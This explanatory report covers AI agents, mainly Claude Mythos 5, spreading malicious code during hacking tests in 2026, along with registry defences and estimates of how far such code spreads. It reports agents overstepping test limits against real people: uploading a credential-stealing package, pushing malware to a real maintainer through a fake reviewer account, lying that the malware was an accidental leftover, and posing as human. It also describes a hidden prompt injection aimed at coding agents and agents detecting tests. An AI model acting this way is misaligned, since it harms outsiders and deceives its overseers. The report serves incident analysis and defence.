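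After the incidents, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By 31 August both had resumed under new rules. In the company's own tests, a monitor now watches for a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to more strongly isolated machines.

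Companies that test unreleased models for Anthropic with reduced safeguards must now agree to similar practices. Their test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. They should check that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a task is impossible.

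The rules also say that a prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. If the network is misconfigured, a claim that there is no access becomes false and may lead the model to dismiss real websites as simulated, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies. Prompts should also state which systems and actions are within the exercise. The instructions for Mythos 5 had followed neither rule.

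These changes should make a similar upload less likely, but they work only before a package reaches a registry. They also cover only Anthropic and its testing partners.

Anthropic also looked for incidents it had missed. Its July review had covered 141,006 test runs, and in August it discovered another group of runs with internet access. These included a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Irregular had also built this exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. It found no other incident as serious as the four it already knew about, so mlflow-ui may be the only malicious package of this kind that its models have published during its own testing.

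### METR's independent review

Nearly all the detailed evidence about the incident comes from Anthropic, which made the model and had an interest in how the public understood its behaviour. The company has released the transcript of the run, which Hakan says is 1,022 pages long, so outsiders can check many of Anthropic's statements about the model's actions. They can't repeat the replay experiments in the same way without access to Mythos 5.

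METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks from about early September and could be extended.

METR had not published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Two other METR reviews from the autumn, both covering sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, are easy to confuse with this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on that report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much greater access to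 internal data, but examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Irregular was also investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Until findings from one of these investigations are public, the claim that all 15 hosts belonged to security vendors rests on Anthropic's judgement and the circumstances of the upload.

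## August to December 2026: coding agents and update bots as possible carriers

Malware scanners ran mlflow-ui because they look for new packages, but other automated systems also run code from strangers. Coding agents, language models that write and run software for a programmer, install packages as they work, and update bots look for newer versions of the packages a project already uses. Both played a part in a second incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a week after the first.

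### The AI Security Institute's incident

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* on unsanctioned agent behaviour counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the tests, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this position attacked real targets.

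In the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours, the agent was tasked with breaking into a simulated company network and noticed that one machine there contacted GitHub. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that it searched the internet for terms related to the fictional network and found a real open-source project that happened to match. It then planned to get malicious code into the project. It expected an automated update inside the simulated network to download and run the project's next release, so it needed only the maintainer to accept the code.

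The agent offered the maintainer a plausible bug fix with malware hidden in it. It rewrote the malware twice, and one version stayed inactive on CI servers, so automated tests of the proposed change might have missed it. The agent also created a second GitHub account to pose as an independent user who had checked the code, and timed the two accounts' comments to seem unrelated. It sent emails and five file transfers under other invented names, and two of the transfers had malicious contents. AISI couldn't tell whether anyone had opened the files.

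A GitHub user with no part in the test became suspicious of a related post, ran the code in an isolated container and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent briefly controlled the container but found no credentials there. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the agent watched for GitHub credentials and tried to keep its access to the container. The user did by hand what a detonating scanner does, but without giving the agent credentials, whereas a security vendor's scanner had given Mythos 5 working credentials at most ten days earlier.

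The maintainer refused the change and closed the proposal. The agent edited its earlier posts and called the malware an accidental leftover from development, but the maintainer didn't change the decision. According to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), the model was still pressing for approval when it used up its text allowance and the run ended.

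AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. On 28 July, its own monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It now plans to monitor its tests as they happen and to require a reason for giving agents internet access.

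### Anthropic's assessment in October

Anthropic called this incident "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It had first judged the mlflow-ui upload less harshly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In some runs, including the worst one, the instructions mistakenly put the intended way into the network off limits, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because AISI found that the model sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed.

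AISI published its own analysis alongside Anthropic's on 23 October, and a longer account followed in November. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted its malicious change. A simulator responded to all the model's actions, so none reached the real internet.

In long runs, a summary replaces the model's earlier history. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. Even with 16 edits, it carried on with the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

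The model called the maintainer simulated partly because it misread ordinary signs of automation. The project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which the model treated as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. A machine in the test network also checked GitHub every minute or two, and the model treated this regularity as a sign that the exercise's designers had staged the maintainer. It had made a similar mistake with the scanners that installed mlflow-ui.

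Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often other models would try something similar. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
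| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models may overstate their improvement, because their output mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89 percent of runs, its output stated that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

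Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked in these exercises but often continued the attack in replays of the original incident. One difference is that the replays start with the attack already under way. This fits Anthropic's hypothesis, quoted by Deutscher, that the summary and the model's earlier actions create "momentum" by implying that someone has approved its course. According to Constantin, newer models also began the attack far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own replays.

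When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated exercises, the main reason was usually practical, such as failing to open an email or GitHub account. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't complete one, it was mostly because they judged that it would be harmful or outside the task. Checks on new accounts may therefore stop some attacks by a model like Mythos 5, but a more capable model might get past them.

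### Text written for other coding agents

During the worst run, Mythos 5 also tried to get other AI systems to run its code. It hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, a public post that reports a problem with a project. The instruction was invisible to people viewing the page but readable by a coding agent that fetched the issue's underlying text. Mythos 5 addressed it to three widely used coding agents by name and told them to download and run a script. This is a prompt injection, text written to make a language model follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's.

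Coding agents make useful carriers because programmers let them read project discussions and run commands. An agent that obeyed the hidden text would have run the script on its user's machine, possibly with access to that person's passwords and keys. In their public accounts, neither AISI nor Gooding reports that any coding agent did so. The only person known to have run the code was the GitHub user who was suspicious of it, and who ran it deliberately in an isolated environment.

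However, agents used material that other agents had left in public. An agent in one Mythos 5 run put a GitHub access token in a public post so that its malware could communicate through GitHub. Agents in separate runs found the token and took over the account. Agents used one of the account's repositories as a message board, where they left working instructions for each other.

These agents were working on the same challenge, so they had a reason to look for help and trust what they found. A programmer's coding agent has a different task and may have protections against hidden instructions. The message board therefore shows that agents can pass tools to each other without human help, but it is weak evidence that ordinary coding agents would run code planted by a stranger.

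### Coding agents as installers

A coding agent may run harmful code by installing a harmful package during ordinary work, even if it never reads a hidden instruction. For example, if a program needs to read a spreadsheet, the agent can choose and install a package for this before its user has seen the name. Any install-time code then runs with the agent's access.

Bloom Security, a company that sells protection for such machines, measured how often this happens at dozens of large organisations. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports its figures:

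| Measure | Typical machine | Developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 3 | 5 or more |
| Packages that agents install per month | About 70 | Up to nearly 350 |

Bloom also reports two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines. That is 60 to 90 a month if the figure covers the whole machine, or 300 to 450 if it is for each agent and the machine runs five. These totals exclude the packages that each installed package brings with it, so code from considerably more strangers could reach the machine.

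These figures measure exposure, since nearly all of the packages were presumably harmless. In the one risky case Bloom describes, it blocked a customer's agent from installing a package affected by a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing. The feature identified a project by its GitHub repository name instead of a permanent number, so an outsider who obtained an abandoned name might have been able to publish as the project. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable until GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Adebayo doesn't say that anyone had tampered with the blocked package.

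A coding agent that installs malware can pass it on in two ways. The malware may steal a publishing key from the machine, as Shai-Hulud did. The agent may also add the package to the project's list of dependencies, so every colleague and build server that installs the project will fetch it too.

### Package hallucination

Package hallucination, in which a language model recommends a package that doesn't exist, becomes dangerous when someone registers the invented name. An attacker would look for names that models invent repeatedly, because a name invented only once probably won't be requested again.

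A missing package normally causes an error, which gives the programmer or the coding agent a chance to notice the mistake. Once a stranger has registered the name, the installation succeeds. An agent that only checks whether a package exists will accept the stranger's package. To avoid this, the agent would have to check for something the stranger can't easily create, such as a mention of the package in the official documentation of the software it supposedly belongs to.

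Lanyado's 2024 experiment with huggingface-cli is evidence that an invented name can attract real users, including large companies. Once an invented name appears in a company's installation guide, people and build servers can request it without consulting a language model. But Lanyado tested demand for one name at a time when people mostly copied commands from chatbots. His download count therefore doesn't measure how often models from 2025 or 2026 invent names, or how often their agents try to install them.

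The mlflow-ui package also used a name that didn't previously exist, but Mythos 5 took the name from a setup guide, not from another model's mistake. An agent could register a hallucinated name in the same way. Security vendors' scanners would probably still run the package first, and coding agents would run it later if they requested the name.

### Update bots

Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot check for newer versions of a project's dependencies and propose updates. Some projects merge these proposals automatically if the tests pass. Others require a person to approve each one, but harmful code may run before then, because CI usually tests the change first and may install the new version to do so.

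In July 2026, Dependabot ran code written by a misbehaving AI agent. Gooding reports that one Mythos 5 run put malicious package information into repositories that Dependabot processed, and that the setup.py file ran in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub. Dependabot probably ran the file to find out which packages the projects needed, since older Python projects can list their dependencies there. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped from the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

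According to Chaos Labs, the code came from 145 repositories that the agent had created. Dependabot was therefore giving the agent short periods of computing time, much as RubyDoc.info had done for OpenAI's agents in May, rather than spreading a harmful release to other people's projects. The 53 containers can't be compared directly with the 15 hosts that ran mlflow-ui, because one physical machine can run many containers. GitHub eventually suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

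In March 2025, an automatically merged proposal from Renovate brought a human attacker's code into tj-actions. This was a change to the project's own code, not a malicious new version of a package that Renovate had found on a registry.

The main difficulty for an AI agent using this route is that update bots follow only packages a project already uses. No bot would have proposed mlflow-ui, because no project depended on it. The agent would first have to get its code into an established package, either by persuading a maintainer, as Mythos 5 tried to do, or by stealing a publishing key, as OpenAI's agents tried on RubyGems.

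The malicious version must also stay available long enough for the bot to find it. The malicious litellm versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes in March 2026. A bot that checks for updates once a day, at a time unrelated to the attack, would have had about an 11 percent chance of checking during that window. If the exposure lasted 18 minutes, as it did for mlflow-ui, the chance would be just over 1 percent. Thousands of projects may follow a popular package, so even a small percentage can mean many proposed updates. A cooldown longer than the exposure window would prevent them.

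### Which routes have carried an agent's code

Dependabot's processing of repositories is the only one of these routes known to have run a misbehaving agent's code on another organisation's machines without a person choosing to run it.

| Route | Closest documented case | Who made the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update bot reads a repository | Dependabot, July 2026 | AI agent | Ran in at least 53 containers |
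| Update bot proposes a change | Renovate and tj-actions, March 2025 | Human attacker | Entered the project automatically |
| Coding agent reads hidden text | GitHub issue, July 2026 | AI agent | No known coding agent obeyed |
| Coding agent installs a package | Installation that Bloom blocked, 2026 | Unclear, and not known to be malicious | Never installed |
| Someone registers a hallucinated name | huggingface-cli, 2024 | Researcher | Companies adopted an empty package |

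## Estimating how far a harmful package can spread

Malware scanners ran mlflow-ui on 15 hosts, and Dependabot ran other code by the same model in at least 53 containers. A package with more users, or one that stayed available for longer, could have reached far more machines. A rough calculation with explicit assumptions can show how many more.

### Expected runs and breaches

Malware scanners, CI servers and developers install packages for different reasons, so the calculation treats each class of machine separately. It uses two formulas:

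- Expected runs = install rate × exposure window
- Expected breaches = expected runs × chance that a machine holds usable credentials

The install rate is the number of times per hour that machines in the class install the package. Credentials are usable if the malware can read them and a thief can then use them to gain access to something. Adding up the classes gives the totals.

Suppose a harmful package with a modest number of users stays available for two hours. All the rates and chances in this table are invented:

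| Class | Installs per hour | Expected runs | Chance of usable credentials | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 10 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| CI servers | 30 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 90 | | 24 |

Scanners account for 22 percent of the runs in this example but only 4 percent of the breaches. If the registry blocked the package after 30 minutes instead of two hours, every expected number would fall to a quarter of its value.

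The formulas rest on four assumptions, none of which is quite true:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines install the package at a steady rate | Scanners run a new package soon after its upload, then mostly stop | Too many runs over a long window |
| Every run is on a different machine | A build server may install the package many times | Reach is too high |
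| All machines in a class are equally likely to hold credentials | A few machines hold keys to very popular packages | The average hides rare, very large breaches |
| The thief receives and uses every usable credential | Firewalls stop some, and the thief may overlook others | Too many breaches |

Assuming a steady rate is particularly inaccurate for scanners. The 15 hosts that ran mlflow-ui in 18 minutes amount to 50 an hour. At that rate, a package that stayed up for a week would run on 8,400 scanner hosts, which is probably far more than the number watching PyPI. The formula suits CI servers and developers better, because they install popular packages throughout the day.

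### Malware that copies itself

A worm can keep spreading after the original package has gone, so the estimate needs one more number, the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number. This table shows what would happen to a worm that starts on 15 machines:

| New infections per machine | New infections in the tenth round | Total machines after ten rounds |
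|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 30 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 103 |
| 1 | 15 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 865 | 2,565 |
| 2 | 15,360 | 30,705 |

If the average is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Its final size is the starting number divided by one minus the average, so 15 machines at an average of 0.9 would lead to 150 in all. If the average is exactly one, the worm infects the same number of machines each round, and if the average is above one, each round is larger than the last.

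For a worm that spreads through packages, the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects is roughly the product of the chance that an infected machine holds a publishing key, the number of packages the key can change, and the number of new machines that install each package before the registry blocks it. Suppose one machine in 1,000 holds a key, and each key can change 17 packages, the number that Shai-Hulud infected at Postman. Each package would then have to infect about 59 new machines to keep the average at one. If the registry blocked packages in half the time, the average would roughly halve, which could make a growing outbreak shrink.

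The average falls as the worm runs out of new machines to infect, and it fell sharply in September 2025 when npm began rejecting uploads that contained known traces of Shai-Hulud. It can also hide large differences between machines, since a single build server with the right key, like Postman's in November 2025, may matter more than thousands of other machines.

The mlflow-ui package didn't publish copies of itself, so its average was zero. But people or agents can do the copying instead. The attackers behind the malicious litellm releases used stolen keys to compromise more packages, and PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as it brings in new credentials.

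### One leak in 15 hosts

One of the 15 hosts that ran mlflow-ui (6.7 percent) leaked credentials that the model could use. Fifteen hosts are too few to tell whether this rate is typical.

An exact 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The lower end is the rate at which 15 hosts would produce one or more leaks only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.025 for this rate, *p*, gives about 0.2 percent. The upper end is the rate at which 15 hosts would produce no more than one leak only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^15 + 15*p*(1 − *p*)^14 = 0.025 gives about 32 percent.

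The true rate could therefore be anywhere from one scanner in 600 to almost one in three. Ten leaks among 150 hosts would give the same 6.7 percent rate, but with an interval of roughly 3 to 12 percent.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the hosts as independent. If one vendor ran several of them, those hosts probably had the same setup and would all have leaked or all have stayed safe. For example, if the 15 hosts belonged to eight vendors, the result would be one leak in eight, with an interval of about 0.3 to 53 percent.

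The rate may also look too high because of how the case came to light. Anthropic was reviewing its tests for signs that a model had reached the internet, and the three incidents it reported in July all involved unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. A package that ran on 15 scanners and leaked nothing might never have been reported publicly.

An attacker usually needs only one leak. If each of 15 independent hosts has a 6.7 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 64 percent. Using the ends of the interval instead of 6.7 percent gives 2.5 percent and 99.7 percent. A scanner that keeps credentials within reach will expose them to every malicious package it runs until its operator changes the setup, so repeated uploads would not be independent trials.

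The 6.7 percent rate is for scanners and is a poor guide to other machines. The tj-actions attack offers better evidence for CI servers. Endor Labs found that 218 (36 percent) of the 614 repositories that ran the malicious action leaked secrets. Many of those secrets were temporary GitHub tokens, which soon became useless. In GitGuardian's sample, 276 affected builds exposed 603 secrets, of which about 139 were longer-lasting. So at most about half of the builds leaked a longer-lasting secret. If the same was true of Endor Labs' repositories, no more than about 18 percent of those that ran the action leaked something a thief could use later. None of the incidents provides a similar rate for developers' own machines.

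### The same code inside the real mlflow package

The mlflow-ui package had no users, but Hakan found 778,243 pip downloads of the real mlflow on the same day, Saturday 18 July. The headline of *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of 30 million downloads a month, or about a million a day. Hakan's lower count is consistent with this, since it covers a weekend day and leaves out installers other than pip.

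If mlflow's downloads were spread evenly over the day, there were about 32,400 an hour, and about 9,700 during the 18 minutes that mlflow-ui was available. An agent could have spread its code through these downloads only by getting it into an official mlflow release, for instance with a stolen publishing key, as happened to litellm.

Even then, 9,700 downloads would not mean 9,700 infected machines, because mirrors and repeated downloads by build servers inflate the count. Hakan's query probably excludes most mirrors, which tend not to use pip, but it includes build servers.

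Pinned versions lower the figure further, because a project pinned to an exact older version adds to mlflow's download count but would never receive the malicious release. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installs fetched the newest version, and mlflow's share may be similar.

Caches also protect some machines. If a company's server keeps its own copies of packages and checks for new versions once a day, it will probably miss a release that lasts 18 minutes. But if the server fetches the malicious version, it may pass that version to many machines, even after the quarantine, while PyPI counts only one download.

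The next table applies these corrections, on the assumption that mlflow's users choose versions the same way litellm's users do and that each machine accounts for 2.6 installations, the ratio of installations to internet addresses in Tschacher's experiment. It also shows what would happen if PyPI took as long to act as it did with litellm in March.

| Stage of the estimate | Blocked after 18 minutes | Blocked after 2 hours 32 minutes |
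|---|---|---|
| Downloads of any version | 9,700 | 82,100 |
| Downloads of the newest version | 3,900–4,900 | 32,900–41,100 |
| Separate machines | 1,500–1,900 | 12,600–15,800 |

The longer window may be more realistic for a popular package that someone has tampered with, because people already trust its publisher. A new project with a copied description and a program that collects passwords looks suspicious at once.

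The number of machines is the least reliable figure in the table. Tschacher counted repeated installations over almost three months, and fewer machines would install a package twice in 18 minutes. If none did, the package would infect as many as 4,900 machines in that time.

The number of breaches is even less certain. Applying the scanners' leak rate of 6.7 percent to 1,500 to 1,900 machines gives 100 to 125 breaches, but the interval around that rate widens the range to between 3 and 600. If all the machines were CI servers that leaked secrets as often as those in the tj-actions attack, there would be about 530 to 660. The same code would almost certainly have reached at least a hundred times as many machines inside mlflow as it did under its own name, but it could have caused anywhere from a few breaches to several hundred.

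### Would one percent of mlflow's users have installed mlflow-ui?

Hakan also calculates that if mlflow-ui had stayed on PyPI and drawn one percent of mlflow's downloads, the false package could have stolen about 7,800 credentials within the first day. He assumed the one percent figure rather than measuring it.

At a mistake rate of one percent, the 9,700 downloads in the 18 minutes would imply 97 mistakes. But Hakan found only 19 pip downloads of mlflow-ui for the whole day, and Anthropic believes that all the hosts that ran it belonged to security vendors. Even if all 19 had been mistakes by mlflow users, the rate would have been 0.2 percent. If none were, the rate was probably below about 0.03 percent, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one mistake in 9,700 downloads.

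This test covers only the package's first minutes. Some people might have found mlflow-ui later through a search or a language model's recommendation. Older experiments ran for long enough to include some of that demand:

| Experiment | Average installs or downloads per day for one name | Share of mlflow's 778,243 downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Bengtson's 1,100 misspelled names | Less than 1 | 0.0001% |
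| Partridge's ntlk | About 140 | 0.02% |
| Lanyado's huggingface-cli | About 330 | 0.04% |
| Hakan's supposition for mlflow-ui | About 7,800 | 1% |

The comparison is rough because the names imitated different packages in different years. The huggingface-cli package is the closest match, since its name also looks like a genuine part of a well-known project. Hakan's figure is more than 20 times Lanyado's, which may still include some automated downloads.

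The figure of 7,800 credentials also assumes that every installation would have exposed one. With 330 installations a day and the 36 percent leak rate from the tj-actions attack, there would be about 120 breaches a day, which is still serious for a package that one agent made while trying to solve an exercise.

### Exposure and reach in five incidents

The actual incidents differ much more in reach than in exposure window. The table adds litellm's October compromise to the four main cases. Wang (2026) says in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the malicious version appeared on PyPI at around 11:40 UTC on 21 October, the release was frozen by 13:23, and container images with it stayed up until 14:20.

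| Incident | Exposure window | Downloads | Machines that ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlflow-ui, July 2026 | About 18 minutes | 19 through pip | 15 known |
| litellm, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 | Unknown, perhaps 46,000 |
| litellm, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Unknown, perhaps 80,000 | Unknown, perhaps 31,000 |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Almost 11 hours for some Postman packages | Unknown | Unknown, with about 12,000 distinct machine descriptions |
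| RubyGems, May 2026 | Varied by package, often unknown | Few or none for many packages | RubyDoc.info's servers and perhaps some scanners |

The machine estimates for litellm again assume 2.6 installations per machine. The October download figure assumes that the malicious version spread at the March rate of about 780 downloads a minute. That figure could be too high, because LiteLLM's users may have become more careful since March.

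The March release of litellm was available for about eight times as long as mlflow-ui but had more than 6,000 times as many downloads. Even per minute, it had over 700 times as many, because litellm's users were already asking for the newest version when the attackers replaced it.

LiteLLM's estimate of about 40 minutes for the March window would widen the contrast in pace. PyPI counted the 119,000 downloads during the attack, so a 40-minute window would mean almost 3,000 a minute. That is well above the package's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions, which is another reason to prefer PyPI's longer window.

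The largest published counts for the March attack are reconstructions of who might have been exposed, according to the security company Corgea (2026). They don't show that attackers used every credential. The threat intelligence company SOCRadar thinks many of the named organisations were probably exposed earlier, through Trivy, so adding them to litellm's reach would count some victims of the Trivy attack as victims of the litellm attack.

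Publishing many packages doesn't guarantee reaching many machines. A single malicious version of litellm could reach far more machines than all the gems OpenAI's agents published in May.

### What scanning costs and prevents

Scanners that run packages increase a harmful package's reach, but they can shorten its exposure window. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on how many other people would have installed the package.

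Scanners add very little to the spread of a package as popular as mlflow. Fifteen scanner runs equal 1.7 seconds of its download traffic. Allowing for pinned versions and repeated installations, an infected mlflow release would reach 15 machines in about ten seconds. The scanners would reduce the total reach if their work led to a quarantine even 15 seconds sooner.

This remains true even if a breach at a security vendor is much worse than one elsewhere. If it did 100 times as much damage and all the machines were equally likely to leak, the scanners would have to bring the quarantine forward by about 16 minutes. That is plausible, since more than an hour passed between the first report of the malicious litellm versions and their quarantine.

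The benefit depends on scanners finding the malware sooner. RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) says the registry's own systems detect 70 to 80 percent of the gems it removes, typically before anyone outside reports them. That figure leaves out malicious gems that nobody has found and doesn't separate systems that read code from those that run it. Reading a package's code doesn't spread it further, so running the package is worthwhile only if it reveals something that reading would miss or take longer to find.

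It is unclear how many of the users who reported the malicious litellm versions in March had relied on a scanner. In October, LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, when it had been on PyPI for almost 80 minutes. If people downloaded it at a steady pace, more than three-quarters of the downloads had happened by then, so a faster response once the staff knew could have prevented only the rest.

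The balance is less favourable for an unknown name. All 15 known hosts in the mlflow-ui case apparently belonged to scanners, so scanners that ran the package to protect other people accounted for its entire known reach. If no scanner had run it, the number of victims would have depended on how many people eventually installed it by mistake. Partridge's ntlk package reached about 50 new addresses a day. At that rate, reaching 15 would take about seven hours. An average name in Bengtson's experiment would take about two months, assuming the usual 2.6 installations per machine.

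A scanner can't easily tell these cases apart in advance. PyPI notes that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often with misspelled names or as part of a plan to get people to install them. A name that looks unused may also appear in a company's setup guide, like the guide that gave Claude Mythos 5 its idea. A scanner that skipped every new package would therefore miss much of the malware.

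Running unknown packages needn't add much risk, however. The formula multiplies the number of runs by the chance of a leak, which is close to zero if the test machine holds nothing worth stealing. Sharma says StepSecurity's test machines contain no production secrets, customer data or tokens for the company's systems. If so, a hundred runs there would add less to the expected number of breaches than one run on the scanner that leaked its credentials to Mythos 5.

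### What a stolen credential is worth

The formula for breaches probably understates the danger from scanners, because it gives every usable credential the same weight. A developer's machine may hold only a key to a small personal project, whereas a scanner may hold a key to its vendor's internal systems, which may hold information about many customers. The only known leak from mlflow-ui led the model to a live database.

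Weighting each expected breach by its likely damage would correct for this, but nobody has published the data needed. The damage may also depend on how quickly the victim notices the theft.

Wang's account of the October attack on litellm shows how much damage one unrevoked key can do. On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The staff soon noticed and replaced the public file, but didn't revoke the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository in the organisation.

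The attacker then made LiteLLM's CI run code that stole more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule that a special account on a device in its office must approve each release. The exposed key led to malware on PyPI after 147 days, and the breach formula would have counted the key's publication in May as a single leak.

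Some harm involves no stolen credentials. The formula would record the RubyGems campaign as a small number of runs on RubyDoc.info with no known breaches. But those runs gave OpenAI's agents access to the internet, and the large number of packages led RubyGems to close sign-ups for four days.

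## What registries can do

Every machine that installs a package gets it from a registry or a copy of one, so a registry can protect all its users with one decision. PyPI, npm and RubyGems have added controls at several points, from opening an account to running a package's code.

### Account checks

The oldest controls make it harder to open accounts in bulk. PyPI already used captchas, email verification and rate limits when bots began registering large numbers of accounts in 2024. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) announced that the registry would refuse new addresses at outlook.com and hotmail.com. A year later PyPI blocked another provider, inbox.ru, after about 250 accounts had created 1,500 projects, according to its *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025).

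Blocking a whole email provider also shuts out its honest users, and PyPI's block on Outlook addresses lasted more than two years. According to Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, PyPI replaced the block in late 2026 with a reputation check on each address, which rejects disposable ones.

The new check might have stopped mlflow-ui, because Claude Mythos 5 registered with a disposable email address from a provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. But the model had already spent hours looking for an address and might have found another. PyPI's requirement for a second login factor didn't stop the model, because it could set one up for its own account.

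Sign-up checks also don't stop someone who takes over an existing account. PyPI therefore looks for expired email domains, which an attacker could buy to reset the passwords of accounts that used them. GitHub reports that since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to notice a takeover, but an owner who uses a recovery code after losing a phone can't publish an urgent fix for three days.

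RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days in May 2026 while it tightened its limits on new accounts. Those limits matter because an agent could get around a cap on uploads per account by opening more accounts. If each account could publish only ten packages, an agent with 1,000 accounts could still publish 10,000.

### Short-lived publishing tokens

PyPI introduced Trusted Publishing in 2023, npm followed in July 2025, and RubyGems supports it too. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains how the system works on npm. A maintainer tells the registry which GitHub repository and build file may publish the package. When that build runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

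Trusted Publishing would have made the March 2026 attack on litellm harder, because the attackers used a publishing token that stayed valid after they stole it. They would instead have had to publish during the build or take control of the release process. The October attacker took control of the release process with stolen GitHub tokens. Trusted Publishing would have made no difference to mlflow-ui, whose publisher was using its own account.

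More than 50,000 PyPI projects use Trusted Publishing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. It works only with build services that the registry supports, which for PyPI are GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. The blogger Stéphane Robert argues that this concentrates risk, because the security of many packages depends on a few large companies while everyone else keeps using long-lived tokens.

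PyPI has also limited what a thief can do with a stolen token. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before then, an attacker could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and a project that pinned the version number without a checksum might have installed it. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says nobody is known to have done this. The rule should disrupt few projects, because only 56 of the 15,000 most popular had waited longer than 14 days to add a file for the newest version of Python.

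### The npm identity flaw

Trusted Publishing is only as reliable as the way the registry identifies a repository. The flaw Bloom Security found arose because npm checked a repository's name instead of its permanent number, even though GitHub's identity token included the number. A stranger who claimed an abandoned name could get permission to publish the package just by adding a build file with the right filename.

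Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The roughly 1,500 vulnerable packages together had over a million downloads a month. That is only several hundred each on average, but a worm could start from any of them.

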